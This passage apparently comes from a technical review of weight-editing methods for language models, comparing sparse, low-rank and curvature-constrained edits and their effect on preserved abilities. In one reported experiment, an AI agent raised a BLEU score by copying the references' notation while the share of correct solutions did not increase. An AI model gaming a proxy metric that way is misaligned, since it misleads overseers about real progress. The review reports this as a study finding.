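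| Method | Restriction on the edit | New facts answered correctly | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 2.1% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | No projection | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Low-rank adapter | Low rank | 9.1% | 63.5% |
| LocBF-FT | One layer | 69.5% | 64.1% |
| AlphaEdit | Little change to layer outputs on preservation data | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| CrispEdit | Flat directions in five layers | 80.5% | 63.8% |

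CrispEdit lowered the benchmark average by 0.1 to 0.8 points across three sets of facts, consistent with Ikram and colleagues' claim of less than 1% degradation on average. The abstract of their conference version extends that claim to safety unlearning. If the result holds, an edit can change many weights and still preserve other abilities.

The choice of directions seems to account for much of this. Fine-tuning without the projection lost 13 points, although the paper doesn't report which layers were trained in that run. Estimating the curvature from 10 Wikipedia samples also lost about 10 points, but with 100 samples the drop was about 1 point. AlphaEdit restricts directions too, and Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, the exact form of its rule is at least as strict as theirs. They attribute AlphaEdit's losses to a threshold that users have to loosen considerably before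 the edits work.

The claim of minimal damage doesn't extend to the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. CrispEdit lowered its benchmark average by 3.9 to 6.7 points, and in the worst case instruction following fell from 48.3% to 32.8%. On the ZsRE facts, training a single layer lowered the average by 3.4 points, compared with 6.7 for CrispEdit, and taught almost as many facts. Even in Llama, CrispEdit lowered accuracy on the science benchmark by 3 or 4 points. With 200 questions, the standard error of one such score is about 3.5 points, so the test is too small to distinguish a real loss of that size from noise.

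CrispEdit also limits where it edits, since the five matrices it changes hold less than 4% of Llama's weights. The tests don't include a sparse edit with the same projection, so they can't show whether sparsity would have added any protection.

### Removing a capability with a low-rank change

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) limit the rank of the change. They argue that switching off whole components is too crude because a capability is spread over many components that also serve other capabilities. Their edit is a rank-2 adapter, so the change to the weights is dense.

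The adapter learns to make the model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a request to translate "hello" into French, training lowers

log p("bonjour") − log p("adios").

The aim is to make the right and wrong answers equally likely, though the formula as written also rewards making the wrong answer more likely than the right one. To protect other abilities, another term penalises the squared size of what the adapter adds to the activations on ordinary text. The objective also has L2 and L1 penalties on the adapter's entries.

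The main tests covered five capabilities of Llama-3.2-1B, including translation and moral reasoning. The researchers measured off-target performance by perplexity on Wikipedia text and by the model's written answers on 24 kinds of task. They report that SCALPEL removed the target capabilities and preserved general ones, while component-level methods either removed little or did severe damage. With about 50 questions per task, each task's score has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the average across tasks is much more informative.

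This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the component-level methods locate important components and add noise to them, whereas SCALPEL trains its change with an explicit preservation term. Every method could also modify only ten components, so SCALPEL's edits are sparse at the component level. Ikram and colleagues' low-rank adapter did little damage, but it also taught the model few of the new facts, so it is weak evidence that low rank protects other abilities.

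### Weight edits found by AI agents

AI agents can now look for sparse edits themselves. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a 2026 blog post by Takehi and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Syed (2026) describes and re-tests the edit in *A Bias in Disguise*. Astra read the weights without using gradients and changed 64 columns in each of two MLP output matrices, a total of 131,072 weights, or about 0.015% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

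In the chosen columns, the edit is

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW,

where u is a direction of length 1. Subtracting uuᵀW once would remove whatever these neurons write along u. Subtracting it six times leaves −5 times the original signal. The edit is sparse, has rank one in each matrix and acts along a single direction, so its success can't show which of these properties mattered. Takehi and colleagues also didn't compare it with a random edit.

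Syed trained edits of different sizes on the model's own correct answers, changing either the weights with the largest gradients or randomly chosen weights. The unedited model scored 15.4% with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Weights trained | Largest gradients | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The choice of which weights to change therefore mattered a lot for the smaller edit but hardly at all for the larger one, which is about the size of Astra's. Syed trained the values at the random positions, so this doesn't show that arbitrary changes would have worked. A low-rank adapter that changed 409 million weights reached 41.0%, so density made little difference to the target either.

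With reasoning switched off, Astra's edit lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 41.0% to 37.2% but slightly raised scores on GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (coding). Syed's 139,750-weight edit barely changed the two mathematics scores and lowered HumanEval from 34.1% to 29.3%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the drop isn't statistically significant, but Syed accepts that the edit may slightly harm coding.

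In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) included random controls from the start. They asked an agent to raise a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model's BLEU score on differential equations by changing at most 131,072 weights. BLEU measures how closely the symbols in an answer match those in a reference answer. In each of three runs, the agent found a different edit that raised the score. Random edits of the same size changed BLEU by less than 0.01 on the problems used during the search.

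The higher scores came from matching the references' notation, such as putting braces around subscripts. When Koltcov and colleagues checked the answers by substituting them into the equations, the share of correct solutions had not increased. The table gives results for second-order equations that the agent never saw, and includes one of the agent's attempts to shrink the model.

| Edit | Weights changed | Change in BLEU, first test | Correct, first test | Correct, second test |
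|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 81% | 83–84% |
| Two rows of the token table | 3,072 | +0.133 | 82% | 84% |
| 64 MLP columns in two layers | 98,304 | +0.145 | 76% | 80% |
| 85 MLP columns in the last layer | 130,335 | +0.110 | 83% | 85% |
| Zeroing 15% of MLP neurons | 173 million | −0.003 | 76% | 79% |

When the ability to preserve is solving equations, the number of weights changed poorly predicts the damage. The edit to 130,335 weights preserved this ability as well as the edit to 3,072. Zeroing 173 million weights left about as many solutions correct as the edit to 98,304, although it didn't have to introduce a new behaviour. The results differ by only a few problems, so the ranking of the edits isn't reliable.

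The researchers also varied the strength of the 98,304-weight edit while keeping its positions and direction fixed. The original model solved 88% of 50 problems, and the edited model solved 80%. Accuracy fell to 64% when the edit was 1.25 times as strong and to 40% at 1.5 times, while BLEU stayed above its original level. The number of changed weights was about the same throughout, so the extra damage came from the size of the change. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in a 7-billion-weight model, only the large agent-written updates did damage.

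Koltcov and colleagues' second task was classifying emotions in short comments, and here the score measured the ability they wanted. The agent's edits raised the score from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45 on new comments, while changing the same weights in random directions had almost no effect. Ordinary ridge regression, written into the rows the agent had chosen, reached 0.42. The paper doesn't report whether these edits affected the model's mathematical ability.

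*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested agents on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights. The agents could write small control programs directly as weights, but they couldn't yet repair language models reliably.

### Whether finding a behaviour shows where to edit it

Many sparse methods assume that an editor should locate a behaviour and make the change there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues challenged this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of older language models. They used *causal tracing*, which corrupts a prompt and then restores activations in one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. The layers that tracing identified were not reliably the best ones to edit. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did.

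The agent experiments are consistent with this. Astra reduced the looping by editing layers 15 and 19, while Syed's smaller edits were concentrated in layers 0 to 2 and had almost unrelated directions. Koltcov and colleagues' agent changed the same notation habits by editing the middle of the model, its last layer or its table of tokens. Habbati and colleagues had already found that random masks worked as well as SalUn's chosen weights for removing an image class.

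Syed's edits also show that a gradient search can instead find weights that substitute for missing bias terms. In the 1,398-weight edit, 64% of the weights were in four columns, each of which multiplies an activation that hardly varies from token to token. Changing such a column adds nearly the same vector at every position, which is what a bias term would normally do, but Qwen3.5 has no bias terms.

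To test this explanation, Syed trained only those four columns, then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors added to the activations of the original model. On 96 problems, the vectors gave 45.8% accuracy and the edited columns 42.7%, against 11.5% for the original model. Training four random columns, which also contain 4,096 weights, gave about 20% on the full set. The columns selected using gradients were an effective place to intervene, but this doesn't mean the looping originated there.

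Where an edit is made can still matter for side effects. Orgad and colleagues' random controls barely changed benchmark scores because most of the randomly chosen weights had little influence, and CrispEdit requires knowing which directions other abilities depend on. To preserve them, an editor needs to know what else a change would affect, and finding the target behaviour isn't enough to determine that.

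### How far the outputs move

If an ability shows in a model's outputs, an edit can harm it only by changing those outputs, so KL divergence is a more direct measure of potential damage than the number of weights changed. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared how much earlier ability models lost after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning. The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. It did better than the size, sparsity or rank of the weight changes, and better than changes in internal activations. The researchers also traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning updates to bfloat16 rounding, as later papers did.

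Output drift correlates with forgetting across training runs, but that doesn't prove that drift causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues came closer to showing causation in a small image-classification experiment, where they chose training labels that solved the new task with as little drift as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. But they studied training on whole tasks, so the relationship may not hold for an edit to a thousand weights.

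Output drift explains some results that sparsity doesn't. Zhang's edits changed only eight attention heads but produced a high KL divergence on multiple-choice questions, while CrispEdit trains hundreds of millions of weights and limits output drift on its preservation text.

KL doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In Koltcov and colleagues' 98,304-weight edit, the probability of one notation symbol rose from 0.49 to 0.9997. This implies a KL of at least 3.4 nats at the affected tokens, even though writing a formula differently needn't make the solution any worse. KL on prompts chosen to represent other abilities is therefore more useful for measuring preservation than KL on the target, but like any preservation set, it can miss damage to abilities the prompts don't cover.

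### What sparse edits are useful for

Sparse edits can be easier to inspect, even if sparsity isn't what protects other abilities. Syed could trace much of the 1,398-weight edit to four columns and then test an explanation of how they worked. The study of agent-written edits in 7-billion-weight models likewise concludes that this way of editing "adds legibility, not accuracy". But changing few weights doesn't make an edit fully understandable. The 510 weights outside Syed's four columns affected accuracy more by themselves than the 888 inside did, and how they work is still unexplained.

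Sparse edits are also easy to store and undo. Recording the positions and original values of 1,398 weights takes about 8 kilobytes, while a copy of the five matrices that CrispEdit trains takes nearly 600 megabytes. Low-rank adapters share much of this advantage, because developers can store them separately and remove them.

A small edit can also be quick to find. Syed's 1,398-weight edit took less than two minutes to train on 50 examples, not counting the time to generate the examples. Koltcov and colleagues' agent used only two or three of its 50 permitted evaluations to find each notation edit. Small edits are also easier to check, because an editor can feasibly test eight attention heads one by one, but not 294 million weights.

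Editors don't have to choose between sparsity and a preservation constraint. They could, for example,

minimise L_target(θ₀ + δ) + λ‖δ‖₁, subject to ½ δᵀGδ ≤ ε,

where G is the curvature that CrispEdit estimates. The L1 term would favour an edit that is easy to inspect, and the constraint would limit the estimated damage. The two aims can conflict. In the example with two weights, a limit of one changed weight would rule out the only harmless edit.

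In a memory layer like Lin and colleagues', sparsity directly protects other behaviour, because an edit to a few slots can't affect text that retrieves none of them.
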